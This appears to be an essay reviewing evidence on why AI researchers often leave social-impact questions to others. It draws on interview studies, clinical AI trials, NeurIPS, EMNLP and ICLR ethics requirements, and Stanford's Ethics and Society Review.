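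Dividing AI work into separate parts makes it easier to pass on responsibility, but it does not fully explain why some people do so, because others who work with the same kind of technology draw the opposite conclusion. In interviews reported in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one person described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread across them. Others thought developers should answer for the effects because only they know how the system works. One developer argued that his profession could not shift the blame onto the data.

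### Training, and a test of a better method

Many researchers say they don't know how to assess social impact. A new faculty member told Do and colleagues that they felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Others wanted a checklist, examples of good practice or advice on which outside expert to call. Training appears to be weak outside universities too. *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024) reviews 27 qualitative studies of people who research or develop AI. One study covered 42 people in fields including health care and insurance. All knew about the ethical issues, but many felt they lacked training in anything beyond technical matters such as reducing bias in a model.

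If computer scientists leave social impact aside mainly because they lack a method for assessing it, a good method should solve much of the problem. Deng and colleagues designed one, a template with 16 questions in four parts. Researchers first describe the project, then its intended uses, then who might gain or suffer from it, including through normal use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Finally, they decide which risks are most serious and what to do about them. The team revised the template using comments from 25 company researchers and 16 specialists in impact assessment, and tested the seventh draft.

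Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company each had a week to complete the template for a current project. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, ranging from 25 to 150.

| Statement | Interns who agreed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| I would recommend the template to other computing researchers | 15 |
| It could help me draft an impact statement for a paper | 14 |
| It convinced me, or convinced me further, that I should consider negative impact | 12 |
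| It adds value to the research process | 11 |
| I would use it again | 7 |

The template changed what some interns noticed. One was developing technology to assist blind people and had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern thought of several unintended consequences, and later planned to change the design. This is a small piece of evidence that well-meaning people can miss harms that an hour and a half of structured questions would reveal.

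All 15 interns would recommend the template to others, but fewer than half said they would use it again themselves, mainly because it was long and did not suit every field. One intern would complete it "if properly incentivized", for example if the team was going to discuss the answers at a meeting. Similarly, everyone at the universities called unintended consequences important, but nobody looked for them regularly. A method can help people who have already decided to spend the time, but others still need the time and a reward for using it.

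The test was short and had no comparison group. Deng and colleagues recorded what the interns thought of the template but did not assess the quality of their answers. Interns also differ from senior researchers, who were reluctant to give up the time or reveal unpublished work. Seven interns disagreed that the template had helped them overcome practical obstacles, in part because they had not noticed any. They may have been too new to their jobs to have faced deadline pressure from product managers.

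### Does computing look down on social work?

A blunter explanation from some critics is that computer scientists consider social kinds of work inferior. Elish and Watkins suggested this in their account of repair work, and Forsythe did too in her account of what the builders of expert systems counted as work.

Direct evidence is harder to find. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), UCL's report on a survey of AI researchers, concludes that they ignore social science research, although they would like AI to reflect human values. But people can neglect a subject without despising it, just as a machine learning researcher may pay no attention to chemistry. Brown and colleagues cite three studies in which people working on AI treated social impact as a matter of personal or professional preference. This comes closer to showing that social impact has a lower standing than a model's accuracy, which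 researchers don't generally regard as optional.

Deng and colleagues describe a company where a research group wrote guidelines on facial recognition and a development team disregarded them when it built the technology into tools for staff. The incident could support the critics, but the researcher who described it, a psychologist, attributed it to the team's incentives rather than to contempt. The team wanted a prototype as fast as possible and reported to a manager outside research, so it had no reason to listen. Nine of the 25 participants told similar stories of colleagues overlooking advice about social harms.

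To test whether the low standing of social research leads computer scientists to leave social impact aside, a study would need to compare how hiring committees, reviewers and managers treat technical and social research of similar quality. Without that comparison, low standing is a plausible cause, but it has much less support than speed, incentives or distance from the product. Its effect would also be hard to separate from that of incentives, because people in a field show what they respect partly through what they reward.

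### How many accept responsibility?

Interviews can show how people think but not how many think that way. The largest recent attempt to measure this is the survey behind both the UCL report and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026). In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part. Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for the systems' real-world effects.

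The researchers give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 completed responses:

share of invited people in the analysis = 4,260 ÷ 99,516 ≈ 4.3%

People who care about responsibility were probably more likely to answer the survey, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge in general terms, so the true share among AI researchers could well be lower than two thirds. The survey was in English, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and some were social scientists who study AI.

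Even if the two-thirds figure were perfectly representative, it would not show that two thirds accept responsibility for their own work. A theorist can agree that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible but believe that this means the product team. Almost a quarter of the answers to an open question about respondents' greatest worry concerned how other people use AI, including criminals, careless users and those who trust it too much. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. According to the UCL report, researchers want the public involved once the technology exists, but not in deciding what to build.

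There is little sign that AI researchers simply care less than other people. In the UCL survey, they and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. On other questions the evidence conflicts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. It found that 31% of those who work on AI thought companies should be able to train models on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that self-interest may be one reason, because faster research can bring better pay or promotion. But in the UCL survey, university and company researchers were more likely than the British public to want companies to get explicit permission (47% and 43%, against 37%). A quarter of the public answered "don't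 know", and the two surveys asked different questions, so neither result shows whether researchers put their own interests first.

### Do developers in health care think differently?

Medicine might make social effects harder to ignore, since a developer can easily imagine the patient. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a case study of AI developers, the one who worked on health care felt more personally responsible than the others because the system directly affected the well-being of some of its users. This is only one person's attitude, so it is weak evidence about medical AI. The developers also thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and although they tried to prevent harm, they ultimately left the main responsibility to users.

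Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, made a more direct comparison by asking 19 health data scientists and 61 intensive care doctors and nurses how far AI should take over six tasks. The two groups largely agreed. They wanted people and AI to work together on four of the tasks, including documentation and prescribing. They were willing to let AI monitor patients' data by itself, but wanted it kept out of conversations with patients, even if it became good enough, because of the relationship between patients and staff. Among the data scientists, 53% thought AI should be used for diagnosis and 47% did not.

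These data scientists were able to think about the social side of care, but the researchers had asked them to, which is very different from raising the subject unprompted during a project. The data scientists also answered in several rounds and saw the group's earlier answers each time, a procedure meant to bring their opinions closer together, whereas the clinicians gave interviews. The percentages also do not fit the sample of 19 data scientists. Bienefeld and colleagues equate one data scientist with 9.1% of the group, which would be right for a group of 11.

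Some of the comments show that even thoughtful experts can misjudge hospitals. One data scientist supported automatic monitoring, arguing that if the system sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this". An intensive care nurse might disagree. Another said that a doctor would always have to make the final decision about a prescription because software takes no legal liability. This safeguard is sensible, but it also passes responsibility to the doctor.

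Developers in medicine can also leave responsibility for social impact to regulators. Some of the company researchers told Deng and colleagues that they did not need to assess social impact because they worked in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Two participants who trusted regulation or legal safeguards, a computational biologist and a researcher at a financial technology company, had thought only of malicious misuse. When they worked through the template, both found ways people might accidentally misuse their research and agreed that these were worth assessing.

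### From a few dozen interviews to a profession

The interview studies are good evidence that computer scientists in both universities and companies postpone responsibility and pass it on, because two teams found both habits in different groups of people. They also show how this happens, for instance when a student relies on a supervisor who relies on an ethics course. But samples of 20 or 25 people, chosen for variety and willing to talk, cannot show what proportion of the profession does this.

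Most of the 27 studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed took place in North America and Europe, often in technology companies, and 12 did not specifically discuss who the participants were. Many small studies may have reached similar findings partly because they interviewed similar people.

Few of the participants worked in medicine. Do and colleagues recruited specialists in fields such as robotics, security and language processing, and only one of the 25 company researchers listed health care as a research area. The participants' explanations may therefore fit some clinical AI developers better than others. A data scientist at a hospital can walk to the ward and ask what happened to an alert, so distance from users should matter less than it does at a large technology company. A developer at a firm that sells software to hundreds of hospitals is in much the same position as the company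 researchers, with the added temptation to assume that a regulator has already checked the software.

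## How good are the arguments for leaving social questions to others?

Deadlines and career pressures help explain why many computer scientists leave social impact aside, but a view can be correct even if people hold it out of self-interest. There are five main arguments for the practice. Each can be used to argue that an individual researcher need not study the social effects of their work, or that a whole project can do without such study. The first conclusion is much easier to defend.

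### Specialists do best at their own task

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a principled version of this argument in the 1980s. He separated the "correctness problem" of how to build a program that meets its specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether people would want such a program. He thought mathematics could deal with the first, and he left the second to psychology and experiment. On this view, a statistician who spends a month watching nurses does an ethnographer's job badly and neglects work that few others can do. The hospital knows its own wards and can decide how to use the tool, while a regulator checks that the tool is safe.

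Some sociologists who worked with engineers agreed with much of this. In *Of Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, Hughes looks back on studies of air traffic control that began in 1987. The computer scientists who used this research wanted to know what controllers did all day and had little interest in sociological theory. Hughes thought this was reasonable, because social scientists have argued over the same problems for centuries without settling them, and engineers have enough problems of their own. But he was describing a division of labour within a project, in which the sociologists did the fieldwork and the computer scientists tried to use the findings in their designs.

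Dijkstra's separation works only if the specification is right. The developers of the algorithm that measured medical need by cost met their specification, since the model predicted costs well. The mistake was specifying cost as the target. An organisation that divides the work strictly may have nobody whose job is to notice such a mistake.

Hospitals and regulators are also less able to handle social questions than the argument assumes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers published their test of it. Doctors who use language models are in a similar position. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) points out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models cannot reliably indicate when they are unsure. A busy doctor may accept that responsibility without having time to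 review every output.

The argument for leaving social questions to others is therefore sound for individuals as long as someone else has the job, the time, and enough authority to send the specification back. A project manager can check this by asking for that person's name. The argument doesn't justify a project leaving that work out, because it depends on somebody doing it.

### Nobody can foresee the effects of early research

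Researchers often develop a method long before anyone thinks of its most important use. The Gaussian process, the statistical technique in Duke's original design for Sepsis Watch, was developed partly through attempts to estimate the ore in South African gold mines. The mining engineers of the 1950s could not have predicted that it would help a nurse decide when to call an emergency physician, and requiring them to predict such effects would have produced guesswork.

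It is hard to predict the conditions in which people will use an AI system, even when the system is a finished product. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), using Epic's sepsis model as an example.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, its makers can easily change it, but they do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time its effects are clear, people have built equipment, jobs and habits around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Epic could have changed its definition of sepsis quite cheaply before 2018. After the faults became public, it had to build a second version and persuade customers to switch, which many were slow to do.

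The first half of the dilemma seems to justify waiting until the effects are known, but the second half shows that the technology is hard to change by then. Collingridge's own answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on prediction. He recommended choosing technologies that people can alter at little expense, and looking for mistakes early. A hospital can do this by running a tool silently before staff see its output, giving a committee the power to change the workflow, and signing a short contract.

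Effects are also harder to foresee when the work is further from use. Someone who proves a theorem about neural networks can predict little about its effects in hospitals, but a team about to install eye-screening software in a clinic can visit and notice the poor lighting. Hindsight makes such failures look more obvious than they were, but people can foresee some problems with little effort, as the interns' test of the impact assessment template showed.

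Social scientists face the dilemma too. An ethnographer who studies a ward before a tool arrives describes work that the tool may change. Hughes concedes that designers may be building something that changes how people work, but he still considers a description of the existing work essential background. At Duke, the team learned only after the launch that nurses would need to read patients' records before each call.

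The social effects of research are hard to predict, which is a good reason not to expect basic researchers to forecast them. That difficulty also gives a team whose tool is about to reach patients a reason to keep observing after the launch, when many of the effects become visible.

### Engineers cannot act on the criticism

A developer might read a long account of a ward's hierarchy, agree with all of it, and still not know what to change on the screen. Social scientists have made this complaint themselves. Anderson, who directed a Xerox research laboratory in Cambridge and had taken part in the first air traffic control study, made it in *Work, Ethnography and System Design* (1997). He welcomed designers' interest in social science but doubted that anyone had made much progress in explaining what it contributed to design. Designers had expected a fairly settled method and instead found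 social scientists engaged in "almost religious wars" over how to analyse what they saw.

Hughes describes more practical difficulties. Software engineers liked diagrams but ethnographers wrote prose, so his group experimented for a time with a program that linked the two. Industry engineers worried that ethnography wasn't methodical enough. It was also unclear how a close study of one control room could help design a system for an entire organisation.

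The best-known reply is from Dourish, in *Implications for Design* (2006), a paper for the main conference on human-computer interaction. Ethnographic papers in that field usually ended with a section called "Implications for Design", and reviewers tended to mark down papers that lacked one. Dourish, himself a professor of informatics, argues that this is the wrong test of ethnography, for several reasons:

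- It treats ethnography as a way of collecting facts about users. Much of its value lies in the analysis, which gives designers new ways of thinking about a setting.
- It makes designers the judges of what counts as useful. Computer scientists dislike it when other sciences treat them as hired programmers, and social scientists can object for the same reason.
- It assumes that designers finish a technology and users then receive it. In practice, people adapt technologies and give them new meanings, so part of the design happens during use.
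- It favours studies that recommend a product. Sometimes the most useful result of a study is advice about what not to build.

An example from Anderson shows the difference between facts and analysis. During the First World War, the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski lived among the Trobriand Islanders, who sailed hundreds of miles across dangerous seas to exchange apparently worthless necklaces and amulets. An observer could record every voyage and still not understand why the islanders went. Malinowski argued that the exchanges held the society together. A designer who knew only the facts might have tried to make the deliveries faster without considering their social role.

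Dourish does not object to design recommendations as such, and he cites the air traffic research as a case where fieldwork and design worked well together. Psychologists had previously tried to model the plan in a controller's head. That approach had led to features such as automatic conflict alerts, which controllers refused to use. The fieldworkers found that controllers worked as a team and monitored each other's radar, radio traffic and paper strips. Designers can use that finding, for example by keeping the information where colleagues can see it.

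His case is convincing for academic research, where a study can change how a field thinks without improving any product. It is less convincing for a hospital that pays for fieldwork on a particular tool. The hospital is entitled to ask what it should do differently, although "don't buy this" and "hire another nurse" should both count as answers.

A finding often has to reach the right person before anyone can act on it. A programmer could do little about Duke emergency physicians' dislike of redundant calls, but the committee in charge of the workflow changed the rules. Developers may also call a criticism impractical when it is merely unwelcome, especially if it concerns the product's purpose. An engineer can reasonably decline to read sociology that is irrelevant to their decisions, but the project still needs someone who can turn the findings into decisions and a manager with the authority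 to carry them out.

### Delay costs lives

This argument has the most moral force, because patients are already being harmed without the tool. Wu and colleagues ask critics of medical AI to consider what they are comparing it with. They tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Following the AI's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. If a good tool is ready, delaying it for six months of interviews on a ward could lead to deaths.

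"Doing nothing" is a low standard, since a patient who is waiting for a specialist still has a doctor. But the question behind it is fair, and an invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a tool would save two lives a month in a group of hospitals if it works as intended. There is also a chance, p, that it does harm, perhaps because staff neglect other patients while they answer its alerts. In that case it costs three lives a month. On average:

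lives saved per month of use = 2 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 2 − 5p

If the chance of harm is 10%, each month of use saves an average of 1.5 lives, so a six-month delay loses nine. If the chance is 50%, each month of use loses an average of half a life, so the same delay saves three. At 40%, the expected numbers of lives saved and lost are equal.

The hospitals could use the six months to find out whether the tool is harmful, but this calculation counts them as time lost. Suppose they plan to use the tool for three years, and a six-month study would reveal any harm with certainty, in which case they would drop it. They could launch the tool without a study, wait for the study, or launch it while studying it.

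| Chance that the tool does harm | Launch without a study | Study first, then launch | Launch and study together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 lives saved | 57 | 67.5 |
| 20% | 36 | 48 | 54 |
| 50% | 18 lives lost | 30 lives saved | 27 |

At a 20% chance of harm, for instance, waiting for the study saves an expected 48 lives (30 months × 2 lives a month × 0.8), because the tool is used only if it is good. Launching without a study saves an expected 36 lives, an average of one a month for 36 months. Waiting is better than launching without a study once the chance of harm exceeds 10%. Launching and studying at the same time is the best of the three options until the chance of harm reaches 40%.

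The result also depends on the size of the benefit. If a working tool saved only one life every two months, waiting would be the best choice if the chance of harm were above about 14%. People who argue against waiting because the need is urgent therefore need evidence that the tool saves lives, not just a high accuracy score.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung as a hospital system introduced an approved AI tool in stages. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month and diagnoses took no longer, but patient mortality did not change. Delaying the tool might have deprived the hospitals of considerable capacity, but these results give no sign that more patients would have died.

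The example overstates the value of waiting for a study, because it assumes the study would reveal harm with certainty, and no real study does. But social research need not cause any delay. Duke's team worked on Sepsis Watch for two and a half years before the launch, which left plenty of time to observe how the emergency department worked. Urgency is a good reason for a machine learning specialist to leave the fieldwork to someone else, but it is also a reason for the project to start that fieldwork early and continue it while the system is in use.

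### Better models will remove the problem

The last argument has grown stronger as models have improved. In one version, general models will adapt to each setting without developers having to study it. In a more radical version, AI will work without a clinician, so there will be no alerts for doctors to ignore and no awkward phone calls.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy scholar, and Abe Baker-Butler defend the second version in a reply that Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). They reviewed studies since January 2024 that compared physicians with AI, and concluded that keeping the physician involved "will produce more harm than good". They compare keeping the physician involved to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when driverless cars would kill fewer people. Emanuel also co-wrote an opinion piece with a narrower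 claim in its title, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026).

Several recent studies support at least the narrower claim. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but leading models alone scored higher. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) also compared doctors with and without AI help. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft compared its diagnostic system directly with doctors.

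Tests with real patients are rarer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tried Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by text, at a primary care clinic in Boston. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also rely on Zeltzer's study of 461 patient visits.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Written plans for outpatient cases that puzzled a generalist | Leading models alone did best, then doctors with AI, then doctors without it |
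| *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* | Interpreting the cases of 307 orthopaedic patients | AI help improved the results of 81 doctors at every level, and trainees with AI beat experts without it |
| Microsoft's study, in Revell | Step-by-step diagnosis of complex cases | AI alone was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Interviewing 100 clinic patients, then suggesting diagnoses and a plan | AI alone and clinicians were similar overall, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective |
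| Zeltzer's study, in Wachter | Treatment recommendations for 461 visits | AI's recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to them |

These tests mostly measure how well someone reasons about a case when the relevant information is available or easy to request. The Microsoft study, for example, took place under "controlled simulation conditions" (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). All five results concern the quality of a diagnosis or plan, and none shows whether patients recovered sooner or lived longer.

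In the Boston study, clinicians could read AMIE's conversation with the patient, including its list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment. The study therefore compared AI alone with clinicians who had AI help, and the two performed about equally well. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, so a newer system might do better. But the clinicians' advantage was in practicality and cost, where it helps to know what a particular clinic can offer and what a particular patient will manage to do.

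Wu and colleagues' results can support opposite conclusions about the physician's role. Many physicians left out good recommendations the AI had given them. Those who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and some with access never used it. Emanuel would see this as a reason to remove the physician. But the physicians also thought of appropriate steps that the AI had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than the AI did. A hospital could therefore improve how physicians and the AI work together instead, which is a sociotechnical task.

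The idea that models will adapt to any setting by themselves has less support. Wu and colleagues altered their cases in ways that should not have affected the advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. Every model they tested did worse on the altered cases, although systems that looked up medical sources before answering declined less. Models may well overcome this weakness, but they cannot adapt to facts that nobody has recorded, such as which senior physician resents calls during a shift change.

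In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, volunteers did poorly with chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the volunteers were relaying someone else's symptoms from a script, and that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. They add that expert physicians rated an earlier version of AMIE well above doctors at drawing out the complaints of patient actors. Their criticism of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't explain why volunteers who described very similar symptoms got conflicting advice, or why some received the right suggestion and did not choose it.

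Wachter, a physician, agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases, but objects that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value the rest. He compares doctors to hotel doormen, who do things an automatic door can't, such as hailing a taxi or noticing a suspicious visitor. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen, unlike doctors, do not make deadly mistakes. The American Medical Association also insists that doctors must remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*), but it represents the profession whose jobs are at stake.

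Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They are equally critical of people who identify such an obstacle and stop there, or who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. They think the next step is to ask whether trials could be made faster and more efficient.

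Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its principles, so it states a position without testing it. The radiology study partly fits that position. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, and 12% by the second year. Their working habits took more than a year to adjust to a tool already in place. Even then, some rejected half of its positive findings and others almost none. A system that worked without radiologists would avoid this delay, but the hospital would first have to decide to trust it, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes.

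The Boston study illustrates how much organisation even limited independence requires. Patients had to have an account on the clinic's website, use a computer rather than a phone, and speak English as their main language. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with their mental health. Recruitment was so slow that they raised the payment to patients from $25 to $50. A physician watched every conversation live and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. No conversation had to be stopped for safety, so later versions might need less supervision. But a clinic that removed the supervisor would still have to decide who follows up when a patient misunderstands the advice, and what to offer people who have no computer.

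More capable models weaken the case for studying some of today's problems, such as how to word an alert so that a tired doctor reads it. An individual researcher who expects clinicians to stop doing a task soon can sensibly work on something else. But a project that removes the clinician has more to investigate. At Duke, nurses noticed when the tool did not fit the work and found ways around it. Without them, the developers would have to discover such problems themselves.

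## Do conference, funder and regulator requirements change research practice?

If researchers put off social questions because nothing rewards them for asking, whoever controls the rewards could change that. A conference can reject a paper, a funder can withhold a grant, and a regulator can keep a product off the market. A requirement from any of them may change decisions that matter to patients, such as which data to use or how to test a tool, or it may only add a paragraph to a document.

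### From a proposal to a paragraph

In 2018 twelve computer scientists in the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, proposed that peer reviewers judge whether papers adequately considered their negative effects. They called the gap between researchers' rosy view of their work and reality "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". According to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*, the proposal set off a long and combative argument online. One commenter objected that engineers "are not philosophers" and lacked the tools for the job. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that tracks people across cameras, said researchers could not control what bad people did with new technology.

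Another doctoral student, Joseph Redmon, disagreed. A member of the military had told him at a conference how excited he was about using Redmon's image recognition algorithm on drone footage. Redmon then wrote in a paper that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do. The 2018 proposal asked for little more than that and did not require anyone to control misuse, so Zheng's objection only partly applied.

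In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, told authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering "possible societal consequences—both positive and negative" (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). Reviewers had to check that the section was adequate but could not reject a paper because of it alone. The section did not count towards the page limit. Authors had little official guidance on what to write, although two unofficial guides circulated.

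Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 broader impact statements in *AI Ethics Statements*. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a sample of 300. They found that researchers wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, and sometimes recommended ways to reduce harm. The statements differed in how specific they were, how certain they sounded and whether they focused on benefits or harms.

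Studies like these can show what researchers wrote, but not whether writing it changed anything. Most authors had finished their experiments before they had to write a statement.

The 2020 rule had more force in a few cases. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors either revised the impact section or removed problematic data. Prunkl and colleagues' figures do not separate these two conditions, so they do not show how often the rule changed the research itself rather than only the impact section.

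### The checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021 and moved its questions about social impact into a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility. As of 2026, the organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification, but "no" and "N/A" are not generally grounds for rejection, according to the instructions reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026).

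The 2026 NeurIPS handbook does not require a "broader impacts" section, but it says authors should still consider possible harms. Any discussion of harms in the main text now counts toward the page limit, which leaves less space for technical results. The handbook also asks reviewers to reward, not punish, authors for being open about harms.

Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says it rejects papers for gross violations of its code only rarely. The code does set a few firm limits, such as a ban on research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. A ban like that could affect what researchers choose to study, while a question about impact might not.

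*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, shows how little the form can require. Its authors answer "no" to the question of whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. They explain that they briefly mentioned a benefit, making it harder to get a false result by repeated testing, and "did not address any negative societal impacts". The answer is honest, and a statistical method may have few foreseeable harms, but a team building a sepsis alert could give the same answer and still meet the requirement.

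A much larger set of answers comes from EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, which began publishing the checklists of accepted papers in 2025. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, the organisers predicted that authors would want to be "extra careful" as a result. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question and had to give an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. The question on risks had the highest share of blanks.

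Even a "yes" did not guarantee that authors had done what the question asked. Some authors pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a question that depended on it, for instance saying they had created no data or software and then saying they had documented it.

Length is a crude measure of effort, since "not applicable to our work" can be a perfectly good answer. Jinnath and Zhao also had no earlier, unpublished checklists to compare with these, so publication may have made authors more careful, though from a low starting point. Authors complied much better with questions about their experiments than with questions about risks or the treatment of human participants, perhaps because they already had the experimental details.

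Some critics want the separate statement back. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the NeurIPS checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy, and suggests that conferences collect ethics statements when authors register an abstract, a week before the deadline. Authors might write more thoughtful statements with an extra week, but few could redesign a study in that time.

### What happens after a reviewer objects

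The best evidence on whether conferences change research comes from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for an ethics concern. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team looked for later public versions, confirmed 446 by reading each pair of papers, and compared the parts the reviewer had objected to.

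| What the authors changed about the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the team could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, methods or both | 76 | 17% |

Some changes in the 76 papers in the last row were substantial. Authors removed details that could identify people, obtained consent or ethics approval, restricted access to data, or added safety tests. The other 83% of papers at most added text in response to the flag.

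Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version, once the reviewers' influence had ended. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In interviews, one researcher compared peer review to a "coin flip", and another called it "an editorial process". Only three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to talk, so these remarks are examples and don't show how common such views are.

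The 17% could be too low or too high as a measure of the flags' effect. It leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge, and papers that ICLR accepted. But some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag, and the study had no comparison group of similar unflagged papers. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case teams were right to leave their methods alone.

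Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. They would also like an ethics review before the data are collected. Stanford University already has a similar review, but ties it to funding.

### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020. Its founders, who included a computer scientist, a political scientist, a philosopher and a bioethicist, wanted to cover the harms to society that ordinary research ethics committees leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

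1. Researchers applying for a grant submit a short statement with their proposal. It names the project's main risks to society and to particular groups, and says what the team will do about them in its design.
2. The funder picks the proposals it wants to support on merit and sends them to a panel of academics from fields such as anthropology, medicine, computer science and sociology.
3. At least two panel members comment on each proposal. They may point out a new risk, suggest a remedy or recommend a collaborator.
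4. If the panel is worried, the researchers have to reply, sometimes more than once.
5. The funder releases the money when the process is complete. The panel can advise against a grant, but the funder makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a reply on 16, including all six of the largest. It eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller grants, panel members raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

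In the survey people usually quote, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a margin of 37% to 77%. "Influenced" could mean anything from a new research question to a passing thought, and nobody has measured what share of the projects changed.

The interviews are more informative. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change. Six said it was too early to name one but expected the review to affect their work. Five thought the review had changed nothing, and one said it might have changed something if the data had not already been collected. Bernstein and colleagues report that one of the four changed the project's guiding question, but in the quotation they give, the researcher says only "we might flip our whole research approach"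 to put privacy first.

Two of the published cases show the difference between deciding how to design and test a technology and adding text to papers about it. A team developing AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present and testing them on diverse groups of students. Another team, from medicine and electrical engineering, was working on ways to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. The panel asked what features would prevent this. After a meeting and a further exchange, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. The panel accepted the promise, which might influence other researchers.

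This evidence is better than a count of statements but still weak. The review's designers also evaluated it, using researchers' self-reports and no comparison group. Some researchers had applied for the grants partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. It is encouraging that all the respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a reply would do so only if required.

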